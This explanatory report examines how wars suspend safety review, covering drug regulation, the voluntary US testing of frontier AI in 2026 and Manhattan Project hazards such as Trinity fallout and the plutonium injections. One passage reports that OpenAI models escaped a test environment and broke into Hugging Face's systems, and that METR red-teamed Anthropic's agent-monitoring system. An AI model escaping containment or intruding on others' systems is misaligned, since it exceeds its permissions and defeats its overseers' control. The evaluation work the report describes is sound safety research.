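# Wartime mobilization and the suspension of safety review for strategic technologies

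## What is safety review, and how can a war suspend it?

Safety review is any check on a technology's dangers, before or during use, that can delay, change or stop it. Drug regulators, aircraft inspectors and weapons testers carry it out, and many governments require parts of it by law. A government at war wants new weapons, medicines and machines sooner than peacetime procedure delivers them, and it tends to let fewer people make decisions and to keep more of what it learns secret. In past wars officials have waived checks, postponed them and hidden their results, and occasionally they have made them stricter. The effect of war on safety review now matters for artificial intelligence, because the United States leads the development of the most capable AI systems and has been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026.

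Independent evaluation is safety review by people who do not answer to those building or fielding the technology. External scrutiny is the ability of outsiders (legislators, courts, the press, scientists, the public) to see and question the evidence. Car safety in the United States has both. A federal agency crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls and shares the data with the public, as the Associated Press (2026) recounts in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. But either can exist without the other. Government scientists with security clearances can evaluate a weapon independently without showing outsiders the results. A company can publish a report on its own product for outsiders to examine, even if no independent person ran any of the tests.

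### How a new drug gets to market

Medicines are a good example of safety review because Congress wrote much of the procedure into law. Before the first human trial, the manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, its animal data, its trial design, and an ethics board's written approval. The FDA then has 30 days to object, according to *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service primer last updated in 2018. The manufacturer runs trials in three phases, on growing numbers of people, and sends the FDA the data. It may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

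Government staff do most of the reviewing. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. According to the FDA, inspectors also visit the trial sites to look for data that has been fabricated, manipulated or withheld. Each reviewer writes an evaluation, which goes to team leaders and directors, and the FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for its opinion. The agency usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to. None of these people works for the manufacturer, but industry fees have paid for part of the FDA's drug programme since 1992.

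The FDA does most of its checking before a drug is sold. A standard review takes about ten months, and the agency aims to finish a priority review in six. Checking continues while the drug is on the market, since manufacturers must report harmful side effects and the agency can order further studies or restrict distribution. The FDA sees the full application, while doctors and patients get the approved label and the safety information the agency publishes.

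The statutory standard of proof is "substantial evidence", which the FDA has interpreted to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled Phase III trials, though the Congressional Research Service adds that the agency is flexible about this. The difference between the statute and the FDA's interpretation will matter in wartime. Only Congress can remove the words of the statute, but the two-trial interpretation is closer to what lawyers would call a non-statutory requirement, a rule that an agency made for itself and that its officials can drop without a change in the law. Much of what looks like solid legal protection consists of such rules.

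Any such standard rests on a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the modern method for this judgment to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civil nuclear power. Starr separated risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from the risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power he suggested a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. He also held that in a democracy experts should only supply the numbers, and society at large should choose the threshold.

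The United States strengthened its drug rules in response to disasters. The 1906 food and drug law did not require makers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused deaths and birth defects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that in many industries, rigorous outside checks likewise came only after a serious accident.

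### What a war changes

The drug example shows four features of safety review to watch: who reviews, when, by what standard, and who may see the result. Wartime governments typically make three changes to how they develop technology, and each affects different features of review.

A review can be made faster without lowering its standard of evidence. The FDA's priority track, for example, cuts the wait by about four months and leaves the statutory standard unchanged. But some evidence takes a fixed time to gather, however much money is spent. If a side effect appears after a year, a three-month trial will miss it. Speeding up a review becomes suspending it when reviewers have to decide before the evidence they would normally require exists.

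In peacetime, a manufacturer wants to sell a medical product, a regulator judges it, and hospitals decide whether to buy it. When a war centralizes these decisions, the same government may order the product, pay for it, judge it and give it to its soldiers. An FDA reviewer who is independent of the manufacturer may then be less independent of the customer, the government. Centralization can also help safety, since one official who takes a hazard seriously can impose precautions on every laboratory and factory at once.

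Classification legally restricts information to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it. This also narrows the pool of reviewers, because an expert without a clearance cannot sit on the panel. The managers of the atomic bomb project went further with compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that each person knew only what their own task required. Under that arrangement, even an insider may lack the facts needed to recognise a danger.

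### Five ways to suspend a review

"Suspending" a review covers several quite different acts. The table sets out five, with an invented drug case for each.

| Way | What officials do | Invented drug case | What outsiders can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Decline to apply a rule that would otherwise bind | A minister lets a manufacturer skip a compulsory trial | A signed decision, often with an end date |
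| Exemption | Pass a law that takes a whole field out of the rule | Legislators remove army medicines from the regulator's remit | The statute, which stands until repeal |
| Deferral | Allow use first and check afterwards | Doctors give a vaccine while its main trial is still running | Use begins before results exist |
| Starvation | Keep the rule but cut the reviewers' staff, money or access | The regulator keeps its powers and loses its statisticians | Vacancies, missed inspections, thinner reports |
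| Concealment | Let the review go ahead and hide its findings | Officials classify a report on side effects | Often nothing, or a report that never appears |

Peacetime governments do some of these things too. The FDA, for example, defers part of its checking when it approves a drug on condition that the maker carries out further studies. Wartime suspension differs in degree and in its safeguards, chiefly in whether anyone can still withdraw the product if the later results are bad.

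Starving reviewers of staff and concealing results deserve particular suspicion because neither leaves a trace in the law. Someone comparing a country's statutes from before and after a war would find every waiver power and exemption, but would wrongly conclude that review had survived where the reviewers had no staff left. Officials also combine the methods. A government that defers testing and then classifies the results has in practice abolished outside review of that product for as long as the secrecy lasts, though each step alone might be defensible.

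### Who reviews frontier AI models today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The company that builds the model is also its main reviewer. The company's staff test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also test the model's alignment, which is how closely it pursues what its developers and users intend. The company then publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. It chooses the tests, sets the level of risk it will accept, and decides whether to release the model.

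System cards give outsiders something to question, but they are uneven. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice as of December 2025, found that cards often omit details of their methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators who took part. They also note that a firm racing to release a product has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is too risky to release, and that safety teams can come under pressure to sign off early.

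Government testers provide a second check. In the United States they work at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now CAISSI. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements continued on renegotiated terms.

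One tool for this work is the benchmark, a standardized test for models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the centre, on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly, and models mostly answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The makers keep the questions away from the models because a model that has already seen a test will score well whatever its real ability.

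NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after the centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, had tested their systems. Testing that leads to such changes counts as safety review, even though neither body could have blocked a release. The tests remain voluntary. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House settled the framework for such tests by early August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order does not amount to licensing. It also says that the earlier agreements did not let the public see the testing and did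 not include every developer. The administration has acted more forcefully at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The centre now has no permanent head and, the Associated Press reports, has stopped publishing its research.

Private evaluators, many of them non-profits, form another layer of review. Most test models through the same kind of connection that paying customers use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also describes limits on their technical information and time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies promise outside testing in their safety policies "as appropriate" (Anthropic, Google DeepMind) or "when available and feasible" (OpenAI).

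Outside evaluators have begun to get deeper access to AI developers, on a small scale. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with access like that of employees. Developers still decide whom to admit, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what evaluators should examine or how to disclose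 and act on the results.

AI developers have few binding safety-review duties. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models under certain conditions. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, among other things, and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither gives a regulator a power like the FDA's to keep a product off the market until its own staff have approved the evidence.

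Khlaaf and Myers West think there is a more basic problem than access. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for its particular use, not "vehicles" in general. They argue that a general test of an AI model likewise tells a commander very little about whether it can safely help choose targets. They add that corporate secrecy about the model and military classification of its use together prevent independent scrutiny. Their argument about testing is strong for weapons but weaker for public release, where testers can measure a specific hazard, such as help with making a nerve agent. Even there, a score of 67% cannot settle whether a company should withhold a model unless someone has first chosen a threshold. AI companies have mostly chosen their own.

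Where AI safety review is voluntary, officials have hardly any rules to waive. A company can stop inviting evaluators, or an agency can stop publishing, without anyone signing an order. Starvation and concealment are therefore the most likely ways for a war to suspend AI review, and they are also the hardest to date and to prove.

### How to judge a case

Five questions separate a real wartime suspension from something that merely looks like one.

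1. What review existed before the war?
2. What changed, by which of the five ways, and on whose decision?
3. What harm followed?
4. Did the review return?
5. Did the war cause the change, or did something else?

A war can suspend safety review only if that review already existed. An American company that sold an untested medicine in 1917 was not evading safety review, because the law did not yet require proof of safety. Safety review of AI is so recent and limited that it can be hard to tell whether a practice has declined or never took hold.

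Harm counts against a suspension only if the missing review would probably have caught it. Secrecy can hide harm for decades, so a clean record from a classified programme is weak evidence of safety. Delay also does harm, because if a drug works, patients die while it is under review. A fair account of a wartime shortcut therefore has to include the people it saved.

How quickly safety review returns after a war depends on both the law and the regulator's staff. A waiver with an end date expires automatically, but an exemption without one lasts until legislators repeal it. A regulator that has lost its experienced staff may need years before it can use its full powers again, even if they are restored the day the peace treaty is signed.

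It is usually hardest to establish whether a war caused the suspension, because safety review also weakens in peacetime. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which regulators had let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. In American AI policy, a general retreat from safety rules was also under way in peacetime. Trump rescinded his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, thirteen months before the war with Iran began. The case for blaming a war is stronger when officials gave the war as their reason at the time and when comparable fields that the war did not touch kept their checks. It is even stronger if the checks came back after the fighting stopped.

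## How did the Manhattan Project handle its own dangers?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian help. When it began, Congress had passed no law on the safety of reactors or nuclear explosives because neither existed. Hospitals and laboratories followed a few voluntary limits on exposure to X-rays and radium. The project therefore had very little safety review to suspend, and its staff had to invent their own checks while racing to finish the bomb. Secrecy determined who could take part in those checks.

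### Physicists censor themselves

Reactors and atomic bombs both depend on a chain reaction. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, strikes certain uranium atoms, they split and release energy along with a few more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Chemists in Berlin discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938. Within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, was urging colleagues to keep fission research secret so that Nazi Germany could not use it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the chance of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming one would happen and preparing for it.

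In March 1939 the Columbia group found that uranium released about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, and the group asked *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed.

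Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris, refused to withhold his results. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that Germany and the Soviet Union would get hold of the manuscripts anyway, and a misleading press release had persuaded him that the Americans had already announced the main result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*.

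On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain read it and alerted their governments. Weart argues that this led to official research programmes in both countries. The pact failed because it needed every laboratory to comply and Joliot's team refused.

After war began in Europe, a second attempt to keep fission research out of print worked. Szilard began with his own paper on a reactor made of uranium and carbon. John Tate (1940), the editor of *Physical Review*, acknowledged it on 14 February and, at Szilard's request, did not print it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June the same journal printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan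 and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission.

The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a general system. According to Smyth, he had proposed a censorship committee in April, and around June he began writing to journal editors. Editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee circulated them by mail for comment, then cleared or withheld them. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. The government took no part, and when Szilard asked its uranium committee for help that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

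Breit's committee carried out a kind of safety review, since it looked for dangers and could stop a paper. It had no legal power, so it relied on editors and authors to agree, and in return it promised authors eventual publication and a record of when they had made their discoveries. The promise was kept, and APS News (2024) describes how Tate sent the withheld papers for publication in March 1946. That same year, Congress made much other nuclear information secret by law through the Atomic Energy Act. While their papers were withheld, however, the authors lost the open criticism that normally catches mistakes.

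### The Army takes over

The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Work On The Atomic Bomb* outlines how the government gradually moved the work from its civilian research office to the Army's new Manhattan District during 1942. General Leslie Groves took command in September. Secrecy was compulsory under him, and he relied on compartmentalization.

Secrecy rules applied to workers from the first day. William Wilcox, a chemist at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy" and risked prison if he broke the rule, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. Another recruit worked out the project's purpose from chemistry journals and told his job interviewer. The FBI visited him that night and told him to keep quiet, he recalled to Voices of the Manhattan Project.

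Secrecy also limited what politicians could question. A handful of congressional leaders knew enough to pass the budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating war contracts, began looking into the enormous plant the project was building at Hanford, Washington. He dropped the inquiry when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he had become president.

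Compartmentalization also slowed the work. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the project designed the bomb. The Army had not told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they solved nine in the next three months. Feynman attributed the whole gain to the explanation, but some of it probably came from other changes, since he had also replaced a distracted manager and the group had learned to run several problems at once.

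At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on a regular meeting where scientists from different divisions could discuss each other's problems, despite Groves's misgivings. But almost no information passed between sites, so a hazard that one laboratory understood could go unrecognised at another.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse hydrogen atoms in the air and water, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The energy released might then fuse more atoms until the whole atmosphere burned. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, later called this "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the risk. Hans Bethe,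 a theorist in Oppenheimer's study group at Berkeley that summer, soon found errors in Teller's assumptions, and Teller and his colleague Emil Konopinski studied the question further.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report numbered LA-602. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release energy and heat their surroundings. Hot electrons, however, radiate energy away, and because air is transparent to that radiation, it escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. The three authors compared the two rates using a safety factor:

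*safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained*

A factor above 1 at every temperature means the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that every close collision caused a reaction and that each reaction released the highest plausible energy. Even with these pessimistic assumptions, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it reached that minimum only at temperatures a little above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to consume about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material completely to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If the hot region did grow, it would also cool in a second way, because escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

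The argument was sound, but the project's review of it was weak. Everyone who checked the calculation worked on the bomb, and one of the report's authors had first raised the alarm. Hackaday dates the report to before the test of July 1945, but the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates it to April 1946, nine months after the explosion. The project had certainly done calculations before the test, but it does not seem to have had this full written version by then. The report's authors conceded that their reasoning was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended further work.

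In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere above about three in a million. Later writers treated the number as the project's estimate of the risk. Bethe objected in 1976 that no such estimate had existed, because the physics made ignition impossible. If Compton did name the figure, it was a threshold for acceptable risk that a few scientists had privately chosen on behalf of everyone alive.

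### Accidental chain reactions

Compton had chosen a forest about 25 miles from Chicago as the site for Fermi's reactor, the world's first, to keep the hazard away from the city, but labour troubles delayed construction there. Fermi convinced him that the calculations ruled out a runaway reaction, and Compton let him build on the University of Chicago campus. The Department of Energy's *Hazards and Wastes* adds that Compton did not ask Groves or the university for permission, because he feared they would refuse.

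As precautions, the reactor's builders installed control rods and a safety rod that would engage automatically if radiation rose too high, and gave pocket monitors to workers in hazardous areas. On 2 December 1942 Fermi ran the reactor at less than a watt for a few minutes, then shut it down because radioactivity in the room was rising. His calculations were right, but Compton had kept the decision to run the experiment from the people with the authority to reject it, and people living around the campus did not know about it.

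Compton had wanted to build the next reactor, a much more powerful pilot plant, in the same forest. He agreed to move it to Oak Ridge after staff calculated that a meltdown might spread a lethal concentration of radioactivity over a five-mile radius.

The uranium plants at Oak Ridge faced a different danger, an accidental chain reaction. The plants separated uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, from ordinary uranium. If workers put too much uranium-235 together, a chain reaction would start. It would probably not have caused a nuclear explosion, but the burst of radiation could have killed anyone nearby.

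Feynman recounts how the project discovered the risk of an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring uranium-235, but Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè got there, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. It did not know that water slows neutrons down, which makes them far better at causing fission. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than 1 kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water.

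Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge, where he found more dangers, including containers stacked on both sides of one wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned parts of the plant.

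Other records support the outline of Feynman's story, though not all of its emphasis. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* both confirm that he went to Oak Ridge and advised on safety. Others also worked on the problem. *An Additional Comment on the "Weinberg" Issue*, written by a participant, credits tests that Oak Ridge researchers ran on enriched uranium in 1945, and further tests by staff of the gaseous diffusion plant and Louis Slotin of Los Alamos. The Manhattan District's history of that plant has a section on operating hazards and safety precautions. Feynman's claim that the plant would have blown up without his visit is probably an exaggeration, told for effect many years later. Still, the Army's secrecy had kept the people handling the uranium from knowing about the hazard, and a visitor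 noticed it only because the measurements kept going wrong.

Knowing the physics did not always prevent accidents. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, describe how Slotin and two colleagues loaded the pilot reactor through the night of 3 November 1943. The directors had ordered them not to let it start a chain reaction before morning, but it needed less uranium than expected, and at 4 a.m. Slotin knocked on the directors' doors. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a Los Alamos physicist, dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core during an experiment and died of radiation sickness. The following May, Slotin's screwdriver slipped during a similar experiment, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped assembling such experiments by hand only after this second accident.

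### The spare tubes at Hanford

The project built full-scale reactors at Hanford to make plutonium. The chemical company DuPont designed and operated them, working from a plan by the physicist Eugene Wigner. Wigner's plan had 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, and DuPont increased the number to 2,004.

John Wheeler, a physicist advising DuPont, had worried that splitting uranium might produce a substance that absorbed neutrons and stopped the reaction. Physicists measure neutron absorption in barns. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled that Wheeler calculated the reactor could tolerate a substance of up to about 150,000 barns, and that the strongest absorber then known measured about 50,000. The margin looked comfortable.

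The first reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and shut itself down the next day. Wheeler, Fermi and others identified the cause as xenon-135, which forms when radioactive iodine in the fuel decays. Babcock put its neutron absorption at about 3.5 million barns. Xenon built up as the reactor ran until it stopped the reaction, which could begin again once the xenon had decayed. Operators solved the problem by loading uranium into the extra tubes, which produced enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Babcock was certain that DuPont could not have reached the planned output without the extra tubes. The reactor discharged its first batch of irradiated fuel on Christmas Day.

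Participants disagree about who deserves credit for Hanford's extra reactor tubes. Weinberg (2004), in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, explains that Wigner had planned for 1,500 tubes because Compton had allowed him only 200 tons of uranium, which was then scarce. Weinberg had heard that Fermi first suggested the larger number and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, however, a Hanford veteran repeats a story in which Fermi says 1,500 tubes would be enough. Another letter in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* credits Hood Worthington of DuPont, who had applied the chemical industry's usual margin of one third. The 504 extra tubes fit that rule, since they are almost exactly a third of 1,500. In his own account, Babcock says that he and Graves had warned a DuPont manager that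 the smaller design would probably fail to reach full power.

Some of the project's scientists had complained of DuPont's "excessive caution", according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Wigner thought the company unnecessarily slow. The spare tubes were not strictly a safety measure, since xenon threatened the plutonium supply rather than anyone's life, but they show that engineers could keep a peacetime habit during the war. No law required the margin, and DuPont could have dropped it to save time and uranium. The company kept it because its engineers trusted their own practice over the physicists' calculations. They could also argue their case because DuPont was building the plant and knew the design.

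### The graphite mistake

Secrecy also kept countries from catching each other's errors. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is rare and expensive. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard.

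Later that year Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same measurement in Germany and got a much higher value. Their graphite was probably impure, since even traces of boron absorb many neutrons. Szilard had pressed American manufacturers for purer graphite for this reason. The German programme gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, a historian of the German programme, is more sceptical because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities in 1941 and told the army's weapons office. The office decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. If Walker is right, the Germans found their mistake but kept their plan because of the cost. A reliable published figure might still have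 made purification look worth the expense. Germany also put far fewer resources into a bomb than the United States did, so even with a working graphite reactor it would have been a long way from building a bomb. The Americans did not know this and believed until late in the war that Germany was a close rival.

The secrecy also misled an ally. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 preferred heavy water, and the British adopted their view and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Bothe's report was secret too, so nobody abroad could challenge it. In peacetime, journals would have published the two values within months of each other, and somebody would have repeated the measurement.

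### A new profession and its limits

The project's best work on safety began in Chicago. Staff at the laboratory there started worrying about radiation soon after it opened in early 1942. The Department of Energy describes an April conference where scientists discussed waste, contaminated air and water, and the protection of workers. The laboratory set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. Its physicists designed monitoring instruments, set exposure limits and checked work areas, and they became known as health physicists. Their successors founded a professional society in the mid-1950s, and health physicists now work at nuclear plants and hospitals around the world.

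The health staff could change the project's practices. In 1944 officials at Oak Ridge released diluted liquid waste into White Oak Creek, found more radioactivity in the mud than expected, and suspended the releases for several months. In 1945 the project's medical staff cut the permitted amount of plutonium in a worker's body from 5 micrograms to 1 after seeing the results of animal tests.

At Hanford, producing plutonium usually took priority over safety. Radioactive iodine decays quickly, so operators could have prevented most of its release by storing used fuel for longer before dissolving it. They shortened the wait to get the plutonium sooner, and large amounts of iodine went up the stacks, most of it in 1945. The iodine settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Local residents learned the scale of the releases only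 in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of documents.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. In the preceding months, Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee had warned that the explosion would suck up dust and drop it as radioactive fallout on the surrounding area. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, took the warning seriously. Groves agreed to send out monitoring teams and keep about 160 soldiers ready with vehicles to evacuate residents, but he would not let anyone warn them beforehand because that would have revealed the test. The doctors set the radiation dose that would trigger an evacuation without consulting anyone who might receive it.

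Groves and Oppenheimer wanted a result from the Trinity test before Truman opened talks with Stalin at Potsdam. Storms delayed the test by about an hour and a half, to 5:30 a.m. The cloud drifted north-east. Monitors measured high radiation in a canyon about 20 miles away and the next day found a family living there whom the planners had not known about. They did not evacuate anyone. The Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

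Five days after the test, Warren told Groves in a secret memo that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard over a band about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any future test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. His report was accurate, but it went only to people who already knew about the bomb.

Many families near the Trinity test site drank rainwater collected from their roofs and milk from their own cows. A 2010 review for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that every published assessment had left out the fallout residents swallowed and breathed in. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had caused several hundred cancers, most of them in the thyroid. That estimate is very uncertain because researchers had to reconstruct the diets and doses of 1945 from old readings and interviews.

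Groves had a real reason for secrecy before the test, because the United States was at war with Japan and did not want to reveal the bomb. The case for silence was weaker in the days after the test, since the Army had already prepared a cover story that allowed for evacuating civilians. A warning had to come quickly to do any good, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. By the time Truman announced the bomb on 6 August, about five sixths of the iodine had decayed, and the government still did not warn residents.

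Julian Webb, a physicist at Kodak, detected some of the fallout without official help. After customers complained of fogged film, he traced the damage to packaging from an Indiana paper mill that had used contaminated river water. He published his findings in 1949.

### The plutonium injections

Workers were handling plutonium before anyone knew how the human body absorbed and excreted it. Doctors could measure plutonium in urine, but they could not tell from that how much remained in the body. To find out, they gave people known amounts and measured how much they excreted.

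In April 1945 doctors at Oak Ridge injected 4.7 micrograms of plutonium into Ebb Cade, a Black construction worker who had broken several bones in a car accident. The dose was nearly five times the limit the project soon adopted for its workers. By July 1947 doctors there and at hospitals in Chicago, Rochester and San Francisco had injected eighteen people with plutonium. Science Musings (1994) describes them as "supposedly terminally-ill" and says that neither they nor their families gave informed consent. Some of the patients lived for decades, and at least one had no terminal illness. Doctors also injected six other patients with uranium to find the dose that damaged the kidneys.

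The injections gave health physicists a formula for estimating the plutonium in a worker's body, which they used for decades. The project used the results to protect people, but the patients who bore the risk got no benefit from them. No outside organization could have objected, and the project doctors responsible for protecting workers had approved the experiments.

Insiders were good at finding dangers that threatened the bomb, the plants or the staff. A chain reaction at Oak Ridge would have stopped uranium production, and igniting the atmosphere would have killed the scientists too. In these cases, someone who understood the danger had a reason to speak up and could reach a person able to act. Ranchers, hospital patients and people living downwind of Hanford had no such person to speak for them. The project sometimes knew they were in danger. At Trinity, its own staff measured the danger,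 and Groves and his officers decided that secrecy mattered more.

### What came out afterwards

In January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the project. That April the commission required doctors to inform patients and get their consent before any experimental treatment. Only the last of the eighteen patients, injected in July, has medical records that mention consent. Also in April, however, Colonel O. G. Haywood told officials at Oak Ridge to keep documents about human experiments secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The war had been over for nearly two years, and officials were using wartime classification to protect the agency from criticism and lawsuits at home.

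Most of the patients or their families learned the truth very late or not at all. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of them. President Bill Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments the following January, and it reported in October 1995. The committee found that, with one exception, the patients had probably not known that they were subjects in an experiment that would not help them. It recommended an apology and compensation where officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. Clinton apologised, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people.

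New Mexico residents waited longer for compensation. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid people who had developed certain cancers after living downwind of the later tests in Nevada but left out those who had lived near Trinity. Congress included them only in July 2025, nearly eighty years after the test, when it revived the lapsed programme. It offered $100,000 to people who had lived in New Mexico for at least a year during the testing era and later developed one of the listed cancers. Surviving family members of those who had died could also claim.

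## What happened to drug and vaccine approval in wartime?

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, medicines, unlike reactors, already had a legal safety review. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Part II* of the FDA's own history recounts that the bill stalled in Congress for five years and passed only after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937.

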